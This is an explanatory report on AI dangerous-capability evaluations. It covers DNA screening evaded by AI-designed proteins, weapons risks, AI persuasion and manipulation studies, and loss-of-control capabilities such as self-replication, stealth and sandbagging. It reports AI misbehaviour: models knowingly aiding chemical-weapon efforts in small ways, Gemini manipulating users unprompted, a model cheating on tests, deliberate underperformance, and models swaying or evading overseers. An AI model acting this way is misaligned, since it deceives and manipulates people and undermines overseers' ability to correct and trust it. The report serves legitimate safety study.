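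A design on a computer cannot infect anyone until someone turns it into a physical molecule. Scientists usually order the DNA from specialist companies, many of which compare orders with databases of dangerous sequences. This check is useful because it applies equally whether the design came from a biologist, a chat model, a design tool or an agent that uses all of them.

Microsoft researchers found that AI design tools could produce altered versions of proteins of concern that screening software did not reliably detect. They disclosed the problem responsibly, and updated software detected the altered versions much better. This weakness exists because screening has largely looked for resemblance to known threats, while a design model can produce a sequence that looks different but may do the same thing. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* predicts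 that list-based screening will miss AI-generated agents over time, and calls for systems that assess what a sequence does.

Chan and colleagues also recommend verifying customers and building screening into the benchtop machines that laboratories use to make their own DNA. A system called SecureDNA can check an order against a database of hazards without disclosing the contents of either, which addresses a concern companies may have about revealing valuable designs.

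The coverage of screening matters as much as its accuracy. In the United States, many suppliers screen voluntarily, and CSIS describes practice across the industry as uneven. Inglesby and Hanke want the law to require screening, so that a customer turned away by one company cannot order from another that does not screen.

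## How do chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons differ from biological ones?

Making chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons involves physical checkpoints, as ordering DNA does, and the nuclear checkpoints are much harder to pass. An AI model can supply knowledge but not materials, so its help adds the most risk where a small group could get the materials and one success could grow into a large disaster.

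### What each weapon needs

A pathogen can make more of itself, which chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons cannot do. If each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection. The harm from a toxic chemical depends on how much of it someone makes and releases, so doubling the harm takes roughly twice the material. Radioactive dust can drift, but the amount of it does not grow. A nuclear explosion kills on a vast scale without spreading from person to person, but each additional explosion requires another bomb.

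| | Biological | Chemical | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the harm spread by itself? | Yes, if the disease is contagious | No | No, though contamination can drift | No, though fallout can drift |
| Materials | Organisms that multiply from a small sample, with rules on the most dangerous | Chemicals that often have ordinary uses, with a treaty and export rules on the most sensitive | Radioactive sources, which users need a licence to hold | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium, under guard and inspection |
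| Industry needed | A laboratory | A chemical plant, for large amounts | Little | Enrichment plants or reactors, on a national scale |
| Already public | A large research literature | Much of the basic chemistry | The general idea | General principles, but not detailed designs |
| Main obstacle to mass harm | Skilled laboratory work | Quantity and dispersal | Material, and low lethality | Material |

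The case for ranking biological weapons first among the four depends on how bad the worst outcome could be, because in practice they are not the easiest to use. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, tried both biological and chemical weapons in the 1990s. Its biological attacks caused no known deaths, while its 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people and sent thousands to hospital.

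Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites an estimate of 7 to 13 million excess deaths from COVID-19 and concludes that even a modest rise in the risk of a catastrophic attack deserves high priority. A chemical attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to do comparable damage, which would give the authorities chances to step in. If police had a one-in-five chance of stopping a group at each attack, to use an invented figure, about 11% of groups would complete ten attacks.

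### Why companies group chemistry with biology

AI companies still usually put chemical and biological weapons in one category. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of both in war, and the modern chemical and biological weapons conventions both cover toxins, the poisons that living things make. The two fields also share skills, equipment and a large, legitimate pharmaceutical industry, so a model that can plan an experiment and explain why it failed could help in either. Lack of knowledge may also be what stops a small group from making either kind of weapon, which is rarely true of nuclear weapons.

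Testing focuses mostly on biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers chemical, radiological and nuclear risks in a single page and biological risks in about twelve. Anthropic says it is prioritizing biological threats with pandemic potential for now and will keep examining chemical ones. OpenAI judges the whole category by biology, which works only while a model is weaker in chemistry than in biology, as models were on AISI's question sets. A model built for chemistry could easily be stronger in chemistry.

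### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used machine-learning software to propose molecules that might become drugs. The software normally marked down molecules it predicted would be toxic. For a Swiss conference on new technology and weapons treaties, the company's researchers had it look for toxic molecules instead. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) reports that the software listed 40,000 candidates within six hours. Some were known chemical warfare agents, and many others were new. The researchers admitted that they had never considered this kind of misuse before the conference invited them.

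The researchers made none of the molecules, so the list contains only predictions, some of them probably wrong. An attacker would also have to make a substance in quantity, store it and disperse it. Known agents are already lethal enough, and a longer list would be little help to a group that cannot make those.

The experiment matters more for controls, because a new molecule isn't on any schedule or watch list. The Chemical Weapons Convention would still forbid its use as a weapon, but a supplier or inspector working from a list might not notice it, just as DNA screening can miss an unfamiliar sequence.

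### Small acts of support in Anthropic's tests

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* described new tests in which Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 used a computer's graphical interface, as a person does with a mouse and keyboard. Both models were more open to misuse in this setting. In some instances they were "knowingly supporting—in small ways—efforts toward chemical weapon development" and other serious crimes.

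This is evidence about the models' propensity to help, and it doesn't show that the help would have been useful to a chemist. The word "knowingly" suggests that the models recognised the purpose and that their refusal training failed anyway. The evidence also suggests that developers can't assume a model that refuses a question in a chat window will refuse to pursue the same aim through a series of tasks on a screen.

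News coverage made the finding easy to misread. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* reported it next to the company's conclusion that the risk was low but not negligible. Anthropic wrote "very low", and it was rating the risk of sabotage, in which a model itself takes harmful actions. The sabotage report excludes threats that stem mainly from people deliberately causing harm, so its rating does not cover a person who wants a chemical weapon. Anthropic rated that risk separately in its Risk Report and also called it "very low but not negligible" for known chemical and biological weapons, after accounting for safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests and answers.

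### Why material is the main barrier to a nuclear weapon

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing either takes large, expensive plants that are hard to hide, and international inspectors check that no material is missing from civilian facilities. During the Second World War, the United States spent most of the Manhattan Project's budget on producing the material and only a small part on the weapon itself.

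Knowledge has long been a smaller obstacle to building a nuclear weapon than getting the materials. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists without access to classified information to design a nuclear bomb, and judged their design credible, but they had no materials to build it. A small group with an AI model that could explain all the published information would be in much the same position.

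A state that already has reactors or enrichment plants may have passed the main barrier, and help from AI with engineering or simulation could save it time. The usual argument that AI adds little nuclear risk is therefore much stronger for terrorists than for governments.

Radiological weapons such as dirty bombs, which scatter radioactive material with ordinary explosives, require no enrichment. Getting the material is still the main barrier, but it is lower than for nuclear weapons because medicine and industry use radioactive sources every day. Most lists of threats rank these weapons low because the radiation would probably kill few people, although the contamination and fear could be very costly. AI adds little because scientific knowledge is not what holds most attackers back.

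### Tests that need a security clearance

A company cannot easily check the nuclear part of this reasoning on its own. An evaluator needs to know the correct answer to grade a model's response, and that answer may be classified. The grades could also reveal which details matter. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that the sensitivity of nuclear information makes these risks "challenging for a private company acting alone" to evaluate.

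Anthropic therefore turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the agency had been testing Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment since April 2024. That October, President Biden called on the department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

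In August 2025 the partners announced a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones. NNSA supplied a list of risk indicators but could not share everything it knew, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. The team therefore generated artificial test prompts from examples that NNSA provided, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 of these prompts and that NNSA checked whether the classifier had judged them correctly.

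Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that its classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary testing. The company deployed the classifier on Claude's traffic and said it would share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

On 300 prompts, 96% accuracy would mean about a dozen mistakes, and the figure doesn't distinguish missed threats from false alarms. False alarms matter because nearly everyone who asks about nuclear physics is harmless. A false-alarm rate of 1% would flag 1,000 of every 100,000 harmless conversations, including some with students doing coursework.

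The classifier is a safeguard that recognises worrying conversations, but it does not measure how much a model could help a weapons programme. The published accounts describe the classifier but not Claude's results in the classified tests, so outsiders cannot use these accounts to judge whether models are getting more dangerous in this field.

The arrangement also depends on good relations with one government, because a political dispute can cut a developer off from the only people able to test its models properly. O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, report that on February 27, 2026 the administration told all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a public clash over AI safeguards. A week later, Salem (2026) wrote in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the order mattered to the nuclear agency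 partly because of the classifier partnership.

### Anthropic's list shrinks from four types to two

Three days before that order, Anthropic had changed its own policy. Its weapons thresholds had previously named all four types, but version 3.0 names only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic gave no reason in the policy, its changelog or the accompanying announcement for dropping radiological and nuclear weapons. The announcement did describe the safeguards tied to the old threshold as "primarily" about chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic, 2026), so to that extent the new wording matched existing practice.

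Anthropic's criteria for choosing threats, set out in its Risk Report, suggest a possible explanation. The company looks for high damage combined with high likelihood, a clear role for AI beyond what other technologies contribute, and scenarios that are plausible given history. It also gives weight to threats that arrive with little warning. A nuclear attack by a small group meets few of these criteria. It is unlikely, AI does not supply the missing material, no non-state group has ever built a nuclear weapon, and a programme to produce the material would be hard to conceal. A radiological attack falls short mainly because it would do too little damage. This explanation is an inference from the general criteria.

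Anthropic's usage rules still forbid help with all four types of weapon, and laws such as California's still require the company to consider them. But Anthropic has kept using the shorter list. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about the company's August 2026 Risk Report, lists chemical and biological weapons among three main threats, and no other weapons. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for regulating advanced AI (Anthropic, 2026) named only biological weapons.

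Google DeepMind keeps all four types of weapon in a single domain. Its framework gives no separate argument for including radiological and nuclear weapons, but a long list is easy to keep because the thresholds depend on how much harm an attack would do, whatever the weapon. A dirty bomb might not do the severe harm required by the main threshold but still do the significant harm required by the lower one.

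This coverage is weaker for nuclear weapons than it appears, because both thresholds concern actors with low to medium resources, whom a lack of nuclear material would stop anyway. The states that could make real use of nuclear help may fall outside both. Anthropic's old upper threshold covered state programmes with moderate resources, so version 3.0 removed the best-justified part of the company's nuclear coverage. The threshold for automated research does not yet fill that gap, because the company tests only AI research under it.

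Anthropic's decision to drop its nuclear threshold is reasonable if the threat is small groups, because the threshold would rarely change a decision and evaluators' time is probably better spent on biology. It is harder to defend if the threat is states, and Anthropic should have given a reason for a change this large. Google DeepMind's longer list at least commits the company to keep checking whether the physical barriers still hold. That commitment is of little use without tests by people with security clearance, which Anthropic had arranged.

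## Is the manipulation of people a dangerous capability?

Manipulating people requires an audience but no laboratory or fissile material. In text conversations, leading AI models now change opinions more than champion debaters do. However, most of that change fades within months, and nobody has shown that it leads to harm on the scale of a weapons attack. Developers disagree about whether to treat manipulation as a severe risk. Manipulation could also contribute to loss of control if a model used it on the people supervising the model.

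### How manipulation differs from persuasion

Persuasion is any attempt to influence what someone believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), treats manipulation as the harmful part of persuasion. Rational persuasion openly offers facts and sound reasons, and leaves people free to weigh them. Manipulation gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by misrepresenting information or exploiting a known bias. Deception, which deliberately causes a false belief, is one form of manipulation.

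A model that recommends an investment fund by showing that its fees are lower than a rival's is using rational persuasion. If the model falsely claims that the offer closes tonight, it is manipulating the customer, even if the fund is good. Akbulut and colleagues call this a process harm because it undermines the customer's judgement whatever happens next. An outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation works and the customer is worse off.

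Manipulation is hard to measure separately from honest persuasion because either can lead a customer to buy the same fund, and one conversation can mix good evidence with pressure. Researchers also cannot ethically cause serious harm to test whether a model can cause it. Most experiments therefore measure persuasion of every kind and provide only indirect evidence about manipulation.

### Google DeepMind's exploratory threshold

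Google DeepMind's threshold requires systematic and substantial changes of belief and behaviour in high-stakes settings, so manipulating a single user or slightly shifting opinion would not meet it. The company counts only severe harm beyond what would happen without generative AI, and gives no figure for how large the changes must be.

The definition refers to changes "over the course of interactions with the model", so it seems to cover a model that talks to its targets but may not cover one that only drafts propaganda for people to publish.

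Google DeepMind recommends only moderate security for models capable of harmful manipulation, because it expects the harm to come slowly and society to have defences. This level is enough to protect a model's parameters from insiders and from well-resourced groups other than states. The company recommends the same level for models that help with biological or chemical weapons, because the people those models would help most are unlikely to be able to steal them. The moderate level therefore does not mean that the company considers manipulation less dangerous than those weapons.

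### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. The researchers had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

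| Change to the model or conversation | Added persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, similar in size but with different later training | 3.50 |
| A second model picks the reply most likely to persuade (open-weight models) | 2.32 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction | 2.29 |
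| Personal data about the participant | 0.43 |
| Each additional checkable claim | 0.30 |

Using personal data to tailor messages to individuals made little difference, despite widespread fears about it. Models persuaded best when they packed the conversation with claims, but those claims were often less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Falsehood itself does not seem to persuade, though. When they told a Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive.

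The third row of the table matters most for misuse. Picking the most persuasive reply raised a small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A group with modest resources could do the same with a model no company monitors.

The most persuasive combination of methods had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of the claims in conversations using that combination were inaccurate. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original effect.

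### AI against champion debaters

These results do not show whether a skilled person could do as well. To find out, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments, most of them on UK policy, with 6,923 people (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or to one of six models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

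| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues they debated. As coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They improved too little to rule out chance.

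The AI normally replied in under a second with almost 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. Its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers held it to a debater's length and speed, at which it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how much it writes.

That makes it harder to say whether these conversations were rational persuasion or manipulation. The models offered evidence, as a rational persuader does, but participants could not tell good evidence from bad. Their sense that their partner had lied barely correlated with the share of the partner's claims that were false. People are not really free to weigh 37 claims that they cannot check in a quarter of an hour.

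The researchers also tested behaviour by giving people £1 and a chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the researchers contacted participants again. Among those who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

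### Google DeepMind's manipulation studies

Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure manipulation more directly. In nine studies, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Two-thirds of them discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. The researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques on half of these people; for the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. The other third of participants read cards that favoured one side, so the studies measured the model's effect relative to that of biased reading material.

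Another AI model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear, guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when Gemini was given only the hidden goal. The 8.8% reflects Gemini's propensity to manipulate, since nobody had asked it to use those techniques.

More manipulation did not reliably produce more success. On each of the two topics, policy and investment, both versions of the model beat the cards on three of four measures of belief and behaviour. The instruction to manipulate made a significant difference in only one of those six cases. People changed their minds less in conversations where the model appealed to fear and guilt, and more where it disparaged other groups. These are only correlations, and a model might appeal to guilt because the conversation is already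 going badly.

The model was least effective on health, where the version without instructions to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening an existing preference. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries on most measures. A developer therefore cannot assume that a result from one subject in one country applies elsewhere, or count manipulative phrases instead of running trials with people.

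### From a survey scale to severe harm

A 13-point shift on an agreement scale does not mean that 13% of people will vote differently, because some will move from strong to mild opposition and act as they would have anyway. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which effects on attitudes and on behaviour were unrelated, and the fact-filled conversations that changed opinions best were worse at prompting political action. Their own donation test involved only £1, and Google DeepMind's tests also used small sums.

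The size of the audience limits the effect further. If a campaign persuaded 1% of voters to hold one of these conversations, a 13-point shift among them would move the electorate's average by 0.13 points at first and by about 0.02 points several months later. That could still matter in a very close election, particularly if the conversations happened just before the vote. But the participants were paid to spend a median of 14 minutes talking about policy, and most voters would have to do so unpaid.

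Other kinds of harm require manipulating fewer people. A fraudster needs to persuade only one victim to send money, and the effect needs to last only until the payment clears.

### A front organisation and seven invented journalists

Real influence campaigns have so far used AI mainly for office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned.

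The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026), most of the centre's original content came from local staff who apparently did not know whom they were working for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials.

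OpenAI rated the campaign Category 5 on a six-level impact scale, the first campaign it had disrupted at that level. Yet Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unknown superior. The operators took credit in those reports for events they had nothing to do with, so the reports are poor evidence of success.

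The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish articles and write to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. They placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. OpenAI put this work in Category 4. They also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention and reached only Category 2.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a smaller Russian campaign that used AI-written posts to promote a sham institute. Few people saw a typical post, and OpenAI put the campaign at the low end of Category 3. In all three cases, reaching an audience that trusted the source seems to have mattered more than producing a lot of text.

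The impact scale mostly reflects how far a campaign spreads, so even a Category 5 rating is not evidence that anyone changed their mind. OpenAI also sees only how people use its own models. None of these campaigns appears to have relied on the long conversations that worked so well in experiments, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations have begun using AI to hold conversations with the public.

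### Usage rules or a severe risk?

OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion as a severe risk and relies on usage rules, investigations and bans. The October campaigns support its case for monitoring because they depended on front organisations, false identities and access to the press. Using ChatGPT can also expose an operation, as happened in August, when an investigation of social media posts led OpenAI to the sham institute.

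But bans may come late. The Iranian group's articles appeared from July 2025 to October 2026. Both groups disguised their locations to use ChatGPT.

Google DeepMind treats manipulation as a potentially severe risk, which makes most sense for popular chatbots. An outside campaign has to find people willing to talk, whereas hundreds of millions already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company that controlled such a system, or someone who secretly altered it, could influence which views its answers supported. Repeated conversations might also sustain a persuasive effect that fades after one, although nobody has tested this at length. Labels are not a reliable defence, since research has not found that marking a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive.

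### Persuading the overseers

Hackenburg and colleagues also mention that an AI system with goals its developers did not intend could try to sway the people who audit it. Several reasons for doubting mass manipulation do not apply here. Auditors have to read what the system writes, so it already has an audience. It may need to convince only a few people, and the effect does not have to last for months if they approve a release or grant it network access.

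On the other hand, auditors know they are dealing with an AI model, and they can check its claims against logs and consult colleagues. Knowledge of the subject may also offer some protection. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. The difference is modest, and the participants were members of the public discussing policy, so the experiments did not test whether a model can talk a trained auditor out of a correct judgement.

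Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold would not clearly cover this danger, because the company defines manipulation as a form of misuse, in which a person directs the model. Its threshold for stealth and situational awareness comes closer, since it concerns a model's ability to get around basic oversight. If AI's advantage comes from how much it can write, overseers could protect themselves by limiting the length of a model's defence of itself and checking each claim before they decide.

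## Which capabilities could let an AI system escape human control?

An AI system that could talk an auditor into a wrong decision would still need other abilities to escape human control. It would have to plan over a long period, avoid detection and, if it were to leave its developer's computers, find somewhere else to run. Evaluators mostly test these abilities separately. Long-term planning has the best public measurements, which show rapid progress. Models have also become much better at simplified versions of copying themselves, though not yet at the last steps. There is much less public information about how well they can avoid detection, and little evidence that any model tries to escape without being asked.

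### Why one ability is not enough

Each ability removes one obstacle to escaping human control and leaves the others in place, as with a person trying to build a weapon. For example, a model that could plan a month of work would still stop when its developer switched off the servers, unless it had a computer of its own. If a model could rent servers but couldn't hide the purchase, it might be discovered when the bill arrived.

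| Ability | What it would add to an escape | Ordinary uses |
|---|---|---|
| Long autonomous planning | Carrying a plan through many steps and setbacks | Software engineering, research, office work |
| Getting money and computing power | A place to run without the developer | Buying services and managing servers for a business |
| Copying itself | Survival if someone shuts down the original | Few, since engineers can copy models themselves |
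| Situational awareness | Knowing where it is running and who is watching | Choosing the right tools, recognising its own limits |
| Acting unnoticed | Time before anyone responds | Few, such as authorised security tests |

Developers can't sensibly remove planning or situational awareness from a model, because customers pay for agents that have them. Few customers need self-copying or stealth, so these capabilities are mainly a safety concern. But they draw on the same general skills as useful work. A model that manages servers well for a business is probably also better at managing them for itself.

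A system that stays where it is needs fewer of these abilities. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, and only one involves the model copying itself out of the company and operating alone. In others, it holds back effort on safety research, runs unnoticed inside Anthropic's systems or distorts decisions in a government. A model working inside an AI company already has computing power and doesn't need money, but it would still have to plan, understand its situation and avoid detection.

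### How METR measures long tasks

The most widely used measure of autonomous work is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given success rate, usually 50%.

METR first pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the average of their successful times (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of one very slow person) becomes the task's length. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has this form:

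P = 1/(1 + exp(-a(log₂ h - log₂ t)))

Here P is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's time horizon, and a sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. Item response theory applies the same formula to biology questions, but here the logarithm of human time replaces difficulty.

An agent with a four-hour horizon and a = 0.8 (an invented figure) would succeed on about 83% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 17% of 16-hour tasks. Someone who needed an 80% success rate could rely on it only for tasks of up to about an hour and 12 minutes.

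The time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can keep running. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would not make a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up. METR is referring to work such as debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

A model with a two-hour horizon can consistently solve some two-hour tasks and consistently fail others. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so METR compares them with those of a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who already knew the code would usually be faster.

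### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025). The leading models then had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months. They have grown faster since.

| Date of estimate | Model | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 50 minutes |
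| August 2025 | GPT-5 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models | Up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks |

The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode with the METR researcher David Rein. The latest figure comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. The table gives a similar rate of about four months, since the estimates rose from 50 minutes to 27 hours, or about five doublings, in 20 months. This is only a rough check, because METR changed its tasks in between.

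METR had to make changes because its test suite was running out of tasks that models could not do. In January 2026, the suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the other lengths (METR, 2026). With so few long tasks, the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that the suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

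METR's time horizon trend is more dependable than any single figure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including by counting failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which might also change the doubling time.

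The time a task takes people is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the relationship between the two using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Among tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This weakens comparisons with the earliest models but matters less for recent growth, which has been in time horizons well above 30 minutes.

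The UK AI Security Institute found that in late 2023 the best models almost never completed software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour. By mid-2025, the best models completed such tasks more than 40% of the time.

### Simplified self-replication

AISI also tests whether a model could set up copies of itself on other computers. Its test suite, RepliBench, has 20 evaluations, and the published trend uses 11 of them. They cover four stages: obtaining the model's own trained parameters, obtaining computing power, installing a copy on it, and keeping that copy running. One task is to buy computing time from a cloud provider.

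The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The strongest models did best at getting money and computing power, the tasks closest to ordinary office work. They struggled to install a copy and to keep their access to the machine it ran on.

These tasks are simpler than the real actions, and AISI ran them in controlled environments. To replicate in the real world, a model would have to complete several stages in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance at each of four stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time, even if no one tried to stop it. AISI therefore judged real-world success unlikely for the models it tested, and it had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously.

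That judgement is more than a year old. Time horizons have grown roughly twelvefold since GPT-5, so current models would probably score higher, especially on stages that earlier models failed for lack of persistence. The obstacles also differ between models, because a closed model would have to take its parameters from a company that guards them, while an open-weight model's parameters are already public.

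### Knowing its situation and acting unnoticed

To test a model against Google DeepMind's threshold for stealth and situational awareness, evaluators have to check whether it can use facts about its setting and get around basic oversight well enough that it might significantly undermine human control.

When a model crosses the threshold, Google DeepMind begins periodic assessments of the remaining risk rather than stopping the release. These assessments consider the model's abilities and tendencies, along with the company's defences. They also cover risky uses inside the company, because a model could do damage there before customers have access to it. The framework describes this process but includes no test scores.

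Anthropic's threshold concerns a model that uses powerful access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. It therefore depends more on where and how a model is used than on its skills. The same model could be harmless in a chat window but a concern once an AI company relied on it to write and review code, so testing the model alone in a laboratory isn't enough to determine the risk.

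Published results on stealth mostly concern sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in tests. AISI confirmed that models can do this subtly when told to, including open-weight models several generations behind the leading ones. Models can also do worse on dangerous tasks while still performing normally on harmless ones.

AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of its past tests for signs that models underperform on purpose, or "sandbag", without being told to. It found no model reasoning about doing so. In a few cases, models noticed that they were in a test and acted differently. The search could find only reasoning that a model had written out, so it is good evidence against frequent, open sandbagging but weak evidence against hidden sandbagging.

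### Ability without inclination

An AI system poses a serious risk of loss of control only if it has both the ability to escape and a tendency to try. A capable model with no such tendency would pose little risk unless training or circumstances gave it one. If a model tried to escape without the ability, it would probably fail where people could see it, which would give them a warning. Under Google DeepMind's rules, a model above the stealth threshold can still have acceptable risk if the company judges it very unlikely to have the propensities that serious misbehaviour would require.

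In practice, it's hard to measure what a model can do separately from what it tends to do. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same standard software. Cheating here means exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden strategies. METR found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted these attempts. It also warned that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's summary before publication.

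A model that cheats to get a better score is pursuing a goal by means its overseers have ruled out. This is not an attempt to escape, but it is one part of the propensity that matters for loss of control. Another part would be a tendency to resist correction.

Training is one of the main ways developers correct a model. It works partly by rewarding some of the model's actions, so a model that understood this could choose its actions to influence how training changes it. If a model had picked up an unintended goal and acted this way to preserve it, developers would lose some of their ability to correct the model, even if it never left their servers.

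### Anthropic raises its estimate

Anthropic's published ratings of misalignment risk rose during 2026. In February, the company rated the risk "very low but not negligible". Its later report on Claude Mythos Preview still called the risk very low, "but higher than for previous models", and Anthropic expected that keeping it low would require faster work on safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in its August 14 Risk Report.

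Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as its reason for raising its risk rating to "low". The change was therefore based at least partly on what models had done, not only on better test scores. Anthropic gave no probability, so outsiders can't tell whether "low" means twice the earlier risk or ten times as much. The report also covered an unreleased model, "Model 2", which Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5.

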